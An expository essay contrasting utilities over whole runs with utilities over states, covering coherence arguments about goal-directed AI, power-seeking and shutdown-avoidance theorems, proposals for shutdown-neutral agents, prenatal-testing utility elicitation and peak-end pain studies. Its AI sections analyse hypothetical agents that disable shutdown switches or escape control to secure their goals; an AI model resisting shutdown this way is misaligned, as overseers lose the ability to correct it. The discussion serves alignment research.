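Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous. This means that as more of a history becomes known, the range of utilities it could still receive must shrink towards a single value. They prove that an optimal policy then always exists. Discounted sums of bounded rewards meet this condition if the weights have a finite total, because the distant future can change the score only slightly. The long-run share of holes filled in an endless game of Tileworld doesn't meet it, because that share could still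 be anything from 0 to 1, however many holes the agent has filled or missed so far.

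## An agent that pays to go in circles: what run scores fail to rule out

Run utilities can express many tasks that state utilities can't, but that flexibility makes it hard to call any behaviour irrational. The standard test case is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with the goods it started with but less money.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one cent to exchange an item for one it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B. The agent accepts all three offers and has A again, but it is three cents poorer, and the trader can start over.

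No state utility fits these preferences, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). A run utility can fit them, because the agent may value the circling itself. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) discusses an agent that pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco. Its preferences are circular if they are about cities, but if they are about whole journeys, the agent may just like round trips.

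Run utilities do rule out circular preferences among complete runs. An agent that would choose run x over y, y over z and z over x violates transitivity, whatever the runs contain. But an agent completes only one run, so nobody can observe all three choices, and any three trades we can observe belong to that same run.

### A run utility for any behaviour

For every agent, there is a run utility that makes its behaviour optimal. It gives 1 to each run in which every action is the one this agent would choose at that point, and 0 to all other runs. If each action has only one possible result, the only run from the starting state that gets a 1 is the one the agent produces. If chance plays a part, several runs get a 1. Either way, the agent's expected utility is 1, the highest any agent can get.

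*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Rohin Shah, 2018) uses a slightly different version, which gives the agent 1 point for each step at which it follows its policy. This works if all runs are the same length but can fail otherwise. Suppose the policy's first action ends the run. Following the policy then earns 1 point in total, while a different first action earns 0 but might allow three more steps worth 1 point each. The designer can fix this by giving 0 for every step after the first departure from the policy.

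State utilities can fit any behaviour too if each state contains a record of the past, like an extreme version of the Tileworld counters. Even without a record, a utility function that gives every state the same number makes all behaviour optimal. We can call a behaviour a mistake only if we exclude both such records and such utility functions.

### Whether intelligent agents must have goals

These constructions matter for a debate about advanced AI. Coherence arguments try to show that an agent whose choices can't be described as maximising expected utility will follow a strategy that is worse for it than another it could have followed. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent, because strong optimisation removes such obvious losses. Some readers concluded that a highly intelligent machine must pursue goals, and would be dangerous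 if those goals were even slightly wrong.

Shah accepts that we should expect such a machine to look like a maximiser of expected utility, but points out that we learn nothing from this, because all behaviour looks that way. He describes a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". Neither seems to have a goal, and a trader has no particular way to exploit either. They could even be intelligent, if they predicted the world accurately but didn't use the predictions to choose actions.

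His conclusion is limited. He agrees that nobody would build such a machine. He also expects that an agent with an explicitly written utility function would usually pursue goals, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple. But these are claims about people and what they build, and they need evidence that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't supply.

One response is to assign utilities to states, so that circling counts against the agent. Ngo objects that this excludes reasonable preferences, such as wanting to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. In any given year, there may be no reliable record of whether someone read it the year before, so there might be no single state that shows whether the writer succeeded.

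Scoring states also doesn't help much if each state is a complete description of the world. A traveller who returns to San Francisco is older and has new memories, so the world is in a different state and the choices don't form a circle. Ngo later wrote that he was no longer confident in his two definitions of preference, one for states and one for runs, though he still stood by the broad argument.

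A compromise is to group all runs that differ only in ways nobody would care about. Two runs that differ only in their patterns of twitches then count as the same outcome, so no utility function can favour one exact pattern. This makes the claim that intelligent agents are coherent more informative. However, someone has to decide which differences matter, and the axioms don't help with that.

### Conflicts inside the agent

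Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, while the important question is what is likely. Any behaviour may be consistent with some utility function, but an agent also has internal preferences and beliefs, and these can conflict even if its behaviour looks coherent from outside. An agent that notices such a conflict has a reason to resolve it, and so do its makers.

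Grace's example is an assistant program that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes. A run utility could rank this sequence highest. But if the program's actual goals are to get a good membership and save money, and it just weighs the two differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards.

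She also compares two couples, each in a parked car. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second couple is more likely to drive off eventually.

Grace expects that removing such conflicts usually makes an agent pursue goals more effectively. If an agent is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from 10 to 15 blue balls, it will probably settle on a price of about 12, and is much less likely to start wanting one particular sequence of trades.

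This reply depends on the agent having something like internal preferences and being able to notice and correct conflicts between them. Grace acknowledges that the idea of internal preferences needs more work, and that it isn't clear whether an incoherent creature should always want to reform. She also doesn't know how strong the pressure is, since people still make choices that conflict with expected utility after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. Her argument therefore gives reason to think goal-directed AI is somewhat more likely, but doesn't show that it is inevitable.

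### When a utility function helps to predict behaviour

Another reply is that utility functions differ in how useful they are. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), suggests that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as maximising expected utility.

A program can predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the whole world, worked out the consequences of every possible twitch and picked those with a score of 1 would be much longer and no more accurate. By contrast, tracing a chess program's code by hand would take far too long, but we can often guess its next move by asking what would help it win.

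The construction that fits any behaviour is useless for prediction, because we have to know what the agent will do before we can write the function down. But a short formula, such as the share of holes filled in Tileworld, lets us predict what a competent agent will do on grids we have never seen.

Shah answers that this test for goals doesn't show that a system is dangerous. Many people without technical knowledge understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptops have goals, but that is no reason to fear that laptops will take over the world. The test is also hard to apply to a machine that nobody has built yet, because you would already need to know a good deal about its behaviour.

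### Scoring only the last state

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell prove that some policies are optimal only for a trivial utility function, one that gives every final state the same value and so makes every policy optimal. They assume that the result of every action is certain and that only the final state of a run has value.

For example, suppose the circling traveller can get from any of the cities A, B and C to any other in one step, or stay put, and always goes from A to C, from C to B and from B to A. Suppose also that a run's value depends only on the city where it ends. If the last step starts in A, the traveller chooses C, so C must be worth at least as much as A and B. By the same reasoning, B must be worth at least as much as A and C, and A at least as much as B and C. All three cities must therefore have the same value.

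The general proof works backwards from the end:

1. For each state at each time, calculate the highest final value the agent can still reach. An optimal agent always moves to a state where this number is as high as possible.
2. Suppose the agent could move to x or y from two different states, and it chooses x from one and y from the other. If both choices are optimal, x and y must have the same number.
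3. Follow the policy from x and from y to the end of the run. The two final states it reaches must then have the same value as well.
4. If such contradictory choices link all the final states in a chain, all of them must have the same value.

The reverse also holds. If the contradictions don't link all the final states, we can put the linked ones into groups, rank the groups in the order the agent's choices suggest, and give each group its own number. The policy is optimal for these numbers.

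The result depends on what a state contains. Suppose each journey costs $1, staying put is free, and the state includes both the city and the traveller's money. The traveller's choices still show that all three cities are equally good for any given amount of money. But they also fit a utility function that rises as the traveller's money falls, since circling is the fastest way to lose it. To call the circling a mistake, we have to assume that the traveller would rather keep the money.

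If the last state contains a full record of the run, the theorem excludes nothing. Two different states can then never lead to the same next state, so the contradictory choices in step 2 can't arise.

Wentworth and Lorell also mention that any policy can be optimal again if earlier steps carry suitable rewards, and that the proof fails if the agent is uncertain which state it is in. They still expect the main lesson to hold: coherence restricts agents that plan for distant results much more than agents that care about what they are doing at the moment.

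This still leaves open why an advanced AI would care about distant results. The best answer comes from how developers train such systems. A training process that rewards later results will penalise a system for wasting energy by going in circles, so a preference for circling is unlikely to survive. That is a good reason to expect AI systems to have goals, but it rests on facts about training, so it would not apply to a system trained differently.

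### Keeping options open

Alex Turner studied how the choice of utility function affects whether optimal agents keep their options open, for example by avoiding shutdown. The following example simplifies one of his. An agent controls a lamp. At the first step, it either shuts down, which leaves the lamp dark for the rest of the run, or stays on. At each of the next three steps, it gives one of four commands, which each produce a different colour if the agent is on and have no effect if it has shut down.

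If a utility function gives every outcome a different number, then across all the ways of rearranging those numbers among the outcomes, each outcome gets the highest number equally often. The action that leads to more outcomes is therefore best more often.

| What the utility depends on | Outcomes after shutting down | Outcomes after staying on | Rearrangements in which staying on is best |
|---|---|---|---|
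| Last state of the lamp | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Sequence of lamp states | 1 | 64 | 98.5% |
| Sequence of commands and lamp states | 64 | 64 | 50% |

With ten commands instead of three, the middle figure rises above 99.9999%, while the other two stay the same. The last row shows no tendency either way because the commands count as part of the outcome even when they do nothing. An agent that maximises an arbitrary utility function of this kind will seem to twitch at random.

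Wooldridge's runs include actions, so they belong in the last row. But designers don't choose run utilities arbitrarily. If a designer scores runs by a formula that depends only on the lamp, all 64 runs after a shutdown get the same score, and the agent again tends to stay on. A run utility therefore makes an agent safer only if its scores depend on the right details of the agent's behavior.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises three challenges to the argument that Turner and colleagues built on such results. First, avoiding shutdown is not the same as pursuing a goal to the point of catastrophe. Second, feasible technical measures might remove the threat. Third, knowing what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values tells us little about how that agent will behave. For example, if the lamp's designer gives the dark state the highest number, the agent shuts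 down regardless of the 80% figure.

Turner has also warned against treating rewards as goals. In training, a reward changes the system's later behaviour, but the system doesn't necessarily end up wanting the reward. So his theorems about optimal agents may not describe the agents that training produces.

### Caring about what happens on the way

Steven Byrnes argued in 2021 that AI systems should have preferences about more than future states. An agent that cares only about the distant future usually has a reason to stop people from shutting it down, because it can do more to bring about the future it wants if it keeps running. Byrnes suggested an agent could also want people to remain in control throughout, which is a preference about the whole run.

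Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 points, and the agent has only an 80% chance of finishing because someone may switch it off first. Disabling the switch would make success certain. If only the result counts, disabling the switch raises the expected score from 8 to 10. If the designer subtracts 5 points from every run in which the agent disables the switch, disabling it has an expected score of only 5, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

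The size of the penalty matters, however. If the task is worth 100 points, leaving the switch alone is worth 80 and disabling it is worth 95. The designer must therefore choose a penalty large enough for every task the agent might take on. The designer must also describe every way of escaping control, including ones that don't involve the switch.

### Preferences only between runs of equal length

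Elliott Thornley has studied why it is difficult to design an agent that doesn't interfere with its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes six assumptions behind a result he published in 2024:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of getting a lottery it likes more.
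- Moving probability between lotteries it is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
- It plans by working backwards from its last choice.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the shutdown button, only about the lotteries that result.

Under these assumptions, the agent uses the button to get whichever lottery it prefers. Many agents would probably prevent shutdown because they expect to achieve more if they keep running. The last assumption excludes run utilities like the one above, which subtract points for disabling the switch.

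Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between runs of the same length. Pressing the shutdown button makes the run shorter, so such an agent has no preference about whether someone presses it. The agent can still be useful, because it tries to do well at each length.

No run utility can represent these preferences. Suppose the agent collects coins and prefers a long run with 6 coins to a long run with 5. If it were indifferent between a short run with 2 coins and each of the long runs, transitivity would make it indifferent between the long runs too. So the agent must not rank short runs against long ones, which violates the completeness axiom.

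The agent also needs a rule for uncertain results, and Thornley proposes that it shouldn't pay to shift probability from one run length to another. Suppose the run is equally likely to be short, with 2 coins, or long, with 6. The agent can pay one coin to block the button and make a long run almost certain. An agent that maximises the expected number of coins will pay, since this raises its average from 4 to almost 5. Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length. Blocking the button leaves it with one coin fewer at either length, so it doesn't pay.

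To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues reduce the reward when an agent repeatedly chooses runs of the same length. In a simplified version with a series of ten runs, the reward for each run is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, multiplied by 0.9 for every earlier run of the same length. An agent that collects every coin earns about 6.5 in total if it always chooses long runs, and about 8.0 on average if it chooses long or short with equal probability each time. An agent that can't remember its earlier runs therefore does best by choosing the length at random and then collecting as many coins as it can.

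Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in this way on small grids in 2024. The agents learned to collect coins effectively and to vary the length of their runs. Cullen and colleagues reported further results on grids in 2026. The experiments show that the reward can produce the intended behaviour, but it is harder to tell whether the agents lack a preference between run lengths. If we count the whole series as one long run, the reward is an ordinary run utility, and an agent with complete preferences that maximised it would behave the same way.

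Agents with gaps in their preferences may also be open to a money pump. Thornley's agent might trade a long run with 6 coins for a short run, since it has no preference between them, and then trade the short run for a long run with 5 coins. It would then have something it likes less than what it started with. It can avoid this by never accepting an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down, but then it has to remember what it turned down.

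## Prenatal testing: measuring utilities for states and for whole paths

The preferences in the money-pump examples were invented. A doctor who wants to recommend the option with the highest expected utility has to find out what a real patient prefers, usually by asking questions. Medical researchers have long asked such questions, and in prenatal testing they have had the same women score both separate events and whole paths of events.

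Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, describe a woman's choice between two prenatal tests for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome. Chorionic villus sampling is more accurate than amniocentesis and can be done earlier in the pregnancy, but it carries a higher risk of miscarriage. She can also decline both. She then decides, with or without a test result, whether to end the pregnancy. A miscarriage or a termination may make a later pregnancy less likely.

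In their model, five facts describe an outcome: which test the woman had, whether the fetus has the abnormality, whether she lost the pregnancy, what she knew about the fetus, and whether she later has a successful pregnancy. There are 108 combinations of these facts, and more than 70 can realistically occur. One is amniocentesis followed by a test-related miscarriage and no later pregnancy. A number assigned to such an outcome is a run utility because it scores the whole path. If the utility is a sum of terms that each depend on only some of the five facts, 27 numbers are enough, but a woman's preferences may not fit such a sum.

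### Gambles and years of life

In medicine, the lottery question described earlier is called the standard gamble. Chajewska and colleagues give the example of a pill that cures an illness with probability p and otherwise causes a painless death. If a patient is indifferent between taking the pill and staying ill when p is 0.65, life with the illness has a utility of 0.65 for that patient, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0.

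Interviewers usually ask whether the patient would take the pill at one value of p, then at another, until the answer changes. They may lower p in small steps, alternate between high and low values, or halve the remaining range each time. The procedure affects the final number, and patients make the most errors near the point of indifference.

The time trade-off method doesn't use gambles. Respondents say how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period with the illness. If ten years with the illness are as good as 6.5 healthy years, the illness scores 6.5/10 = 0.65.

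That division assumes that every healthy year adds the same utility. Suppose instead that a patient's utility for healthy years is the square root of their number, and that the patient values ten years with an illness as much as 8.1 healthy years. The time trade-off then gives 0.81 and the standard gamble gives √8.1/√10 = 0.9, even though the patient's preferences are consistent.

In a third method, the visual analogue scale, people mark a point on a line between the worst and best outcomes. This is quick, but they don't have to weigh a risk or a sacrifice, so there is less reason to treat their answers as utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

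### Adding up years or scoring a lifetime

Health economists usually score states and add the results. To calculate quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, they multiply the time spent in each state by a weight for that state. If hoarseness has a weight of 0.9 and muteness 0.8, five years of hoarseness followed by five years of muteness are worth 5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.8 = 8.5 QALYs. Wakker (1996), in *A Criticism of Healthy-years Equivalents*, lists the assumptions behind this calculation:

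- Additivity: what one period contributes does not depend on what happens in the others. This is the kind of condition that lets step rewards replace run scores.
- Utility independence: the weight of a state does not depend on how long it lasts. A patient who answers 0.65 to a standard gamble about ten years should also answer 0.65 when the question is about five years.
- Risk neutrality: a patient is indifferent between ten healthy years for certain and an even chance of five or fifteen.

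None of these can be exactly true of real people, as Wakker says, but they save a great deal of work. For an illness with eight stages, QALYs need only eight weights. If a patient can be in any stage in each of ten years, there are 8¹⁰ possible paths, or just over a billion. Even if patients can only stay where they are or get worse, 19,448 paths remain.

Mehrez and Gafni (1989), in *Quality-adjusted Life Years, Utility Theory, and Healthy-years Equivalents*, objected that QALYs reflect a person's preferences only partly and may therefore favour the treatment the person likes less. They proposed to score each whole path by its healthy-years equivalent, which is the number of years in full health that has the same utility. Mehrez and Gafni (1991), in *The Healthy-years Equivalents*, described how to measure it with two lottery questions. In Wakker's illustration, a patient gives these answers:

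1. Five years of hoarseness followed by five of muteness are as good as a gamble with a 0.97 chance of ten healthy years and a 0.03 chance of death.
2. That gamble is as good as 9.5 healthy years for certain.

The path's healthy-years equivalent is 9.5, whatever weights the patient would give hoarseness and muteness separately.

Critics, including the health economists Anthony Culyer, Adam Wagstaff, and Magnus Johannesson and his colleagues, replied that this is a time trade-off with an unnecessary extra step. If the path is as good as the gamble and the gamble is as good as 9.5 healthy years, then by transitivity the path is as good as 9.5 healthy years, and an interviewer can ask about that directly. The objection doesn't weaken the case for scoring whole paths, since an interviewer can ask a time trade-off question about a path as easily as about a single state.

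Mehrez and Gafni answered with a hypothetical patient who faces 15 years on dialysis. Their two lottery questions give this patient a healthy-years equivalent of 8, while a direct time trade-off gives 11. They argued that the two numbers can differ because a utility function governs risky choices and a separate value function governs choices between outcomes that are certain.

Wakker rejects this defence because expected utility theory also covers outcomes that are certain. Under that theory, the patient's answers would imply that 8 and 11 healthy years have the same utility, although the patient prefers a longer healthy life. Value and utility can differ in how much each extra year adds, but both must rank 11 healthy years above 8. For example, if value is proportional to healthy years and utility is their square root, going from 0 to 9 years adds as much value as going from 16 to 25, but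 three times as much utility.

Healthy-years equivalents also leave out attitudes to risk. Suppose one treatment gives ten healthy years for certain and another gives an even chance of 25 years or 1, an average of 13. A patient whose utility is the square root of healthy years prefers the first, because √10 is about 3.16 and the average of √25 and √1 is 3. QALYs have the same fault when every year counts equally. An analyst can convert the healthy years into utilities before averaging, but the result is then an ordinary utility function for whole paths. Wakker still finds healthy years useful for talking to patients, who understand 9.5 years in good health but not a utility of 0.97.

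He also argues that an invented case in which QALYs fail proves little, because any simplified model will fail somewhere. Adding up step rewards is also a simplified model, so it is more useful for a designer to know how badly it misrepresents preferences in the decision at hand than to know that it can fail.

### Predicting path scores from state scores

Kuppermann, Shiboski and colleagues (1997), in *Can Preference Scores for Discrete States Be Used to Derive Preference Scores*, studied 121 pregnant women who were choosing between chorionic villus sampling and amniocentesis. The women used both a visual analogue scale and the standard gamble to score some of the paths that could follow a decision about testing, and also the separate temporary and lasting outcomes that make up those paths.

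The state scores did not easily predict individual women's path scores, but they predicted the group's averages reasonably well. A regression on the state scores explained 85% of the variation in the average visual-scale scores for paths, or 82% when the researchers fixed the ends of the scale differently. Most of the measured averages fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the predicted ones.

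A formula can predict a group's average score correctly and still be wrong for everyone in the group. Suppose two women give identical scores to a miscarriage and to a later healthy birth. One scores the path containing both events at 0.9, because for her the birth largely makes up for the loss, and the other scores it at 0.5. A formula that predicts 0.7 for each woman matches their average but misses each woman's score by 0.2.

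Kuppermann and colleagues therefore recommend asking an individual patient about whole paths. For population averages, they suggest asking a smaller group about both paths and states, using its answers to estimate the regression weights, and applying those weights to state scores from a larger group. This still requires some path scores. The regression used the weights that best fit the path scores, so its success does not show that multiplying state scores by time and adding them up would work as well.

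Utilities for single states and for whole paths are both useful. Guidelines once recommended offering invasive testing only to women aged 35 or older, or at similarly elevated risk. *Decision Analysis of Prenatal Testing for Chromosomal Disorders* used pregnant women's preference scores to check this rule. If only miscarriage and chromosomal abnormalities count, testing has the higher expected value from the age of 30. But Kuppermann, Feeny and colleagues (1999) found that utilities varied substantially from woman to woman, so no single age limit is likely to suit everyone. Long-term outcomes mattered most to the women in their study, and the researchers advise doctors to discuss the chance of a later birth after a pregnancy loss, which a score for miscarriage alone does not include.

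Researchers still score diseases stage by stage. In *Estimating health-state utility values for family-caregivers of patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy* (2026), members of the public used the time trade-off to value the lives of family caregivers during eight stages of this progressive muscle disease. The average value fell from 0.717 in the first stage to 0.477 in the last. Five years in the first stage and five in the last would add up to 5.97 QALYs. Adding the values this way assumes that the last stage is equally hard for someone who has been a caregiver for years and someone who has just started.

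Opinions also differed widely, and for the last stage the standard deviation was 0.476, almost the same as the average. For at least one stage, 22 participants switched to a "lead-time" version of the question, most often for the severe stages. An ordinary time trade-off cannot give a score below 0, because people cannot give up more years than the question includes. The lead-time version adds healthy years at the start that people can also give up. If someone judges ten healthy years followed by ten years in some state to be as good as eight healthy years, the state scores (8 − 10)/10 = −0.2.

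Other studies infer weights from choices. *United Kingdom value set for the functional assessment of cancer therapy* (2025) used a statistical model to estimate weights from choices in which both health problems and length of life varied. Pain and nausea lowered the value of a health state the most. *The impact of psychological distance on preferences for prenatal screening and diagnosis* (2025) used choices between screening strategies. Pregnant women preferred fewer false results and a lower risk of miscarriage, and generally preferred screening to no screening. Such weights are harder to reuse in a calculation of expected utility, because a weight for a given risk of miscarriage combines how bad the woman thinks a miscarriage is with how seriously she takes that risk.

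### When the question changes the answer

All these methods assume that a person's utilities stay the same however an interviewer asks about them. Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1981), in *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, point out that a gamble question contains four numbers: a sure result, a probability, a better result and a worse one. An interviewer can fix any three and ask for the fourth. Someone who finds a 50% chance of $100 as good as $40 for certain should also answer 50% when asked what chance of $100 is as good as $40.

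Hershey and colleagues re-examined 28 utility curves from five earlier studies. Some studies had asked for the sure result and others for the probability, as the standard gamble does. For results below a target, such as losses, 16 of the 17 curves from the first method showed a taste for risk. With the second method, 9 of the 11 showed the opposite. Different people took part in these studies, so the comparison alone does not prove that the method was responsible. The later version of the paper, *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions* (1982), supports the explanation with experiments and describes four further influences:

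- the probabilities and amounts in the gamble
- whether the questions cover gains and losses together or separately
- whether people take on a risk or pass one to somebody else
- the wording and context of the question

A fixed correction would not remove these effects. *Bias in Utility Assessments* (1989) reports that the size and direction of the bias depend on the gamble, and that giving people explicit starting figures can also change them. Wakker expects the two lottery questions used to measure healthy-years equivalents to increase the bias. People tend to name too high a probability in the first and too many healthy years in the second, and both errors raise the final number.

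The best-known demonstration that answers depend on the question uses simple bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs such as these:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 99% chance of $4 | lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier | 33% chance of $16 | lose $2 | $3.94 |

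About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. If prices and choices reflect the same utilities, the bet someone chooses should also get the higher price. But 127 students, or 73%, gave the riskier bet the higher price in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% of the students never made it. Students who reversed had reported preferences as strong as those of consistent students, so indifference does not explain the result.

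Lichtenstein and Slovic think the reversals occur because people who set a price start with the amount they could win and adjust it down too little. This inflates the price of a bet with a large prize, whereas people choosing between bets have no such starting point. Asking for buying prices instead reduced the reversals but didn't eliminate them. In a third experiment, 14 students received careful instructions, made each decision three times and played for real money. When they had chosen the safer bet, they still priced the riskier one higher 56% of the time. When they had chosen the riskier bet, they priced the safer one higher only 11% of the time.

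Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas. In one typical pair, both bets were worth nine chips on average, and 87% of those who chose the safer bet set a higher price on the riskier one.

Such a person can become a money pump. Suppose someone values the riskier bet at $6 and the safer one at $4, but prefers the safer one in a direct choice. They buy the riskier bet for $6, exchange it for the safer one and sell that for $4, which leaves them $2 poorer without having played either bet.

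### Whether there is anything to measure

Slovic concludes in *The Construction of Preference* that people often construct a preference while answering, which is a stronger claim than that they report their preferences inaccurately. He quotes Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler's comparison with three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing till I call them". On the third view, the utility that a standard gamble elicits did not exist before the person answered.

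Slovic supports this with a 1990 experiment he ran with Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which separated two explanations of the reversals. Intransitive preferences accounted for only 10% of them. In the other 90%, people's choices between a bet and a sum of money did not match the prices they had named, most often because they had overpriced the riskier bet. The effect also occurs with delayed payments. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of people chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

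Slovic explains these results by compatibility, meaning that people give a feature more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. A price is in dollars, so people pricing a bet focus more on the dollars in it. When some of the prizes were dinners or cinema passes instead of money, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

People may still have some stable preferences. Economists who doubted the early results repeated the experiments with stronger incentives and tighter controls and still found reversals, but two later studies eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can therefore learn to be consistent, though we still don't know from this which of their original answers was right. A woman deciding about prenatal testing has little chance to learn this way, since she may face the decision only once or twice and never sees how the other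 option would have turned out.

Constructed answers also make Kuppermann and colleagues' finding about individuals harder to interpret. State scores may have predicted a woman's path scores poorly because one event changes the value of another, as when a later birth might change how she sees an earlier miscarriage. But if her answers also depend on how the question is asked, some of the mismatch is noise, which largely cancels out in an average. Both explanations are consistent with state scores predicting path scores better for the group. To tell them apart, researchers would need to ask the same woman the same question more than once and compare how much her answers vary with the gap between her state and path scores.

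### Asking only what the decision needs

Chajewska and colleagues accept that it is practically impossible to find a person's exact utilities. Their program starts instead from a probability distribution over the utilities a patient might have, estimated from earlier patients, and proceeds as follows:

1. Find the best strategy for the average utilities in the distribution.
2. Estimate how much expected utility the patient would lose, on average, by following this strategy instead of the one that is best for her.
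3. If this loss is below a set limit, recommend the strategy and stop.
4. Otherwise, ask the yes-or-no question that is expected to improve the decision most, update the distribution and return to the first step.

The average utilities are enough for the first step because the expected utility of a strategy is a weighted sum of the utilities of its outcomes.

An example shows how the program chooses a question. Suppose treatment A has an expected utility of 0.6 for a patient and treatment B has 0.3 + 0.5x, where x is the utility of an outcome that B produces half the time. B is better only if x is above 0.6. If all values of x from 0 to 1 are equally likely, B's expected utility is 0.55, so the program starts by favouring A.

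It can now ask whether the patient would prefer that outcome for certain to a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. She says yes with probability 0.4, in which case her x averages 0.8 and B is worth 0.7. If she says no, A is still best at 0.6. The average result after asking is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, a gain of 0.04. Asking about a gamble with a 50% chance of the best outcome would gain only 0.0375, because a yes would still leave some doubt about which treatment is better.

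One answer is enough to make this decision, while a standard gamble would continue until it had found the exact value of x. Similarly, the designer in the two-agent exercise only needed to know that a rare run was worth more than 10. Chajewska and colleagues prove that, when the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the best single question always lies at a point where two strategies are equally good, so the program only has to compare a limited number of questions. It looks just one question ahead because working out the best series of questions would take too long.

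They tested the program with the utilities of 51 women from Kuppermann and colleagues' study, estimating the distribution from four-fifths of the women and using the rest as the test set. The ranges in the table cover different ages of the mother. Losses are on a scale where the best outcome is 1 and the worst is 0.

| | Looser limit on the loss | Stricter limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
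| Largest number of questions | 16 | 16 |
| Average loss | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

For comparison, suppose an interviewer scores 70 realistic outcomes by the standard gamble, and each question halves the range in which an outcome's utility could lie. The best and worst outcomes need no questions. With four questions for each of the other 68, the interviewer asks 272 in total, and each utility is then known only to within a sixteenth of the scale.

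The program's questions were also easier to answer. Over 20 questions, the probability in the gamble was on average 0.21 away from the woman's point of indifference, so the answer was usually fairly clear. The program tended to overestimate the remaining loss, which makes it more likely to ask an unnecessary question than to stop too early.

Some recommendations were poor despite these averages. Under the looser limit, the worst loss was 0.28, more than a quarter of the distance between the best and worst outcomes. The sample was small, and Chajewska and colleagues had to assume that utilities do not change with the mother's age. They also treated the recorded utilities as the women's true ones, so if the original interviews had biased those numbers, the program would have learned the bias and the test would not have revealed it.

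Other methods do not need a distribution of earlier patients' utilities. Wang and Boutilier choose standard gamble questions that reduce the largest possible loss. In the two-treatment example, the patient could lose at most 0.2 with A, if x is 1, and at most 0.3 with B, if x is 0. This rule therefore also starts with A, and the question about a 60% chance again settles which treatment is better. The rule protects patients with unusual preferences, but it may require more questions to rule out utilities that hardly anyone has. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* adds that some questions are not worth asking even if they could improve the decision, because answering them takes more effort than the improvement is worth.

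Asking fewer questions also helps with Slovic's problem, but only when the utilities are well away from the value at which the decision changes. Suppose one method gives an outcome a utility of 0.7 and another gives it 0.8. If the decision changes at 0.4, both methods lead to the same recommendation. If it changes at 0.75, the recommendation depends on the method, and asking more questions of the same kind will not resolve the disagreement.

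## Painful episodes: how people judge a whole experience

Experiments on pain suggest that when people score a past experience as a whole, their scores often don't reflect all of it, including its length. They should if scoring whole runs encourages a long-term view. Scoring a past experience should also be easier than scoring possible futures, as women did in the prenatal studies, because the person knows how every part of it felt.

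Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 male students hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial used the other hand and began the same way, but the water then warmed to about 15 °C over another 30 seconds, which most students found less painful but still painful. Half the students had the long trial first. The students expected to repeat one of the two trials and chose which one, but the researchers never ran the third trial.

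The long trial contains all the pain of the short one plus 30 seconds more, so anyone who wanted as little pain as possible would choose the short trial. But 22 of the 32 students (69%) chose the long one. The students had reported their pain continuously on a scale from 0 to 14. Seventeen of the 21 whose pain fell by at least 2 points in the last 30 seconds chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a repeat of the experiment without the continuous reports, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

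Forgetting doesn't explain this preference, since 17 of the 32 students knew that the long trial was longer. Six thought it was shorter, and nine noticed no difference. Choices correlated only weakly with judged length (0.16) but strongly with judged overall discomfort (0.80). Kahneman and colleagues call the preference a mistake. They note that no student mentioned any advantage of the long trial, and they doubt that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the water.

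### The peak-end pattern

The researchers' explanation is that people judge a painful episode roughly by the average of its worst and last moments, which is called the peak-end pattern. The table applies this pattern to three episodes with one pain rating per minute.

| Pain in each minute | Total | Average | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 8, 8, 4 | 20 | 6.7 | 6 |
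| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 32 | 8 | 8 |

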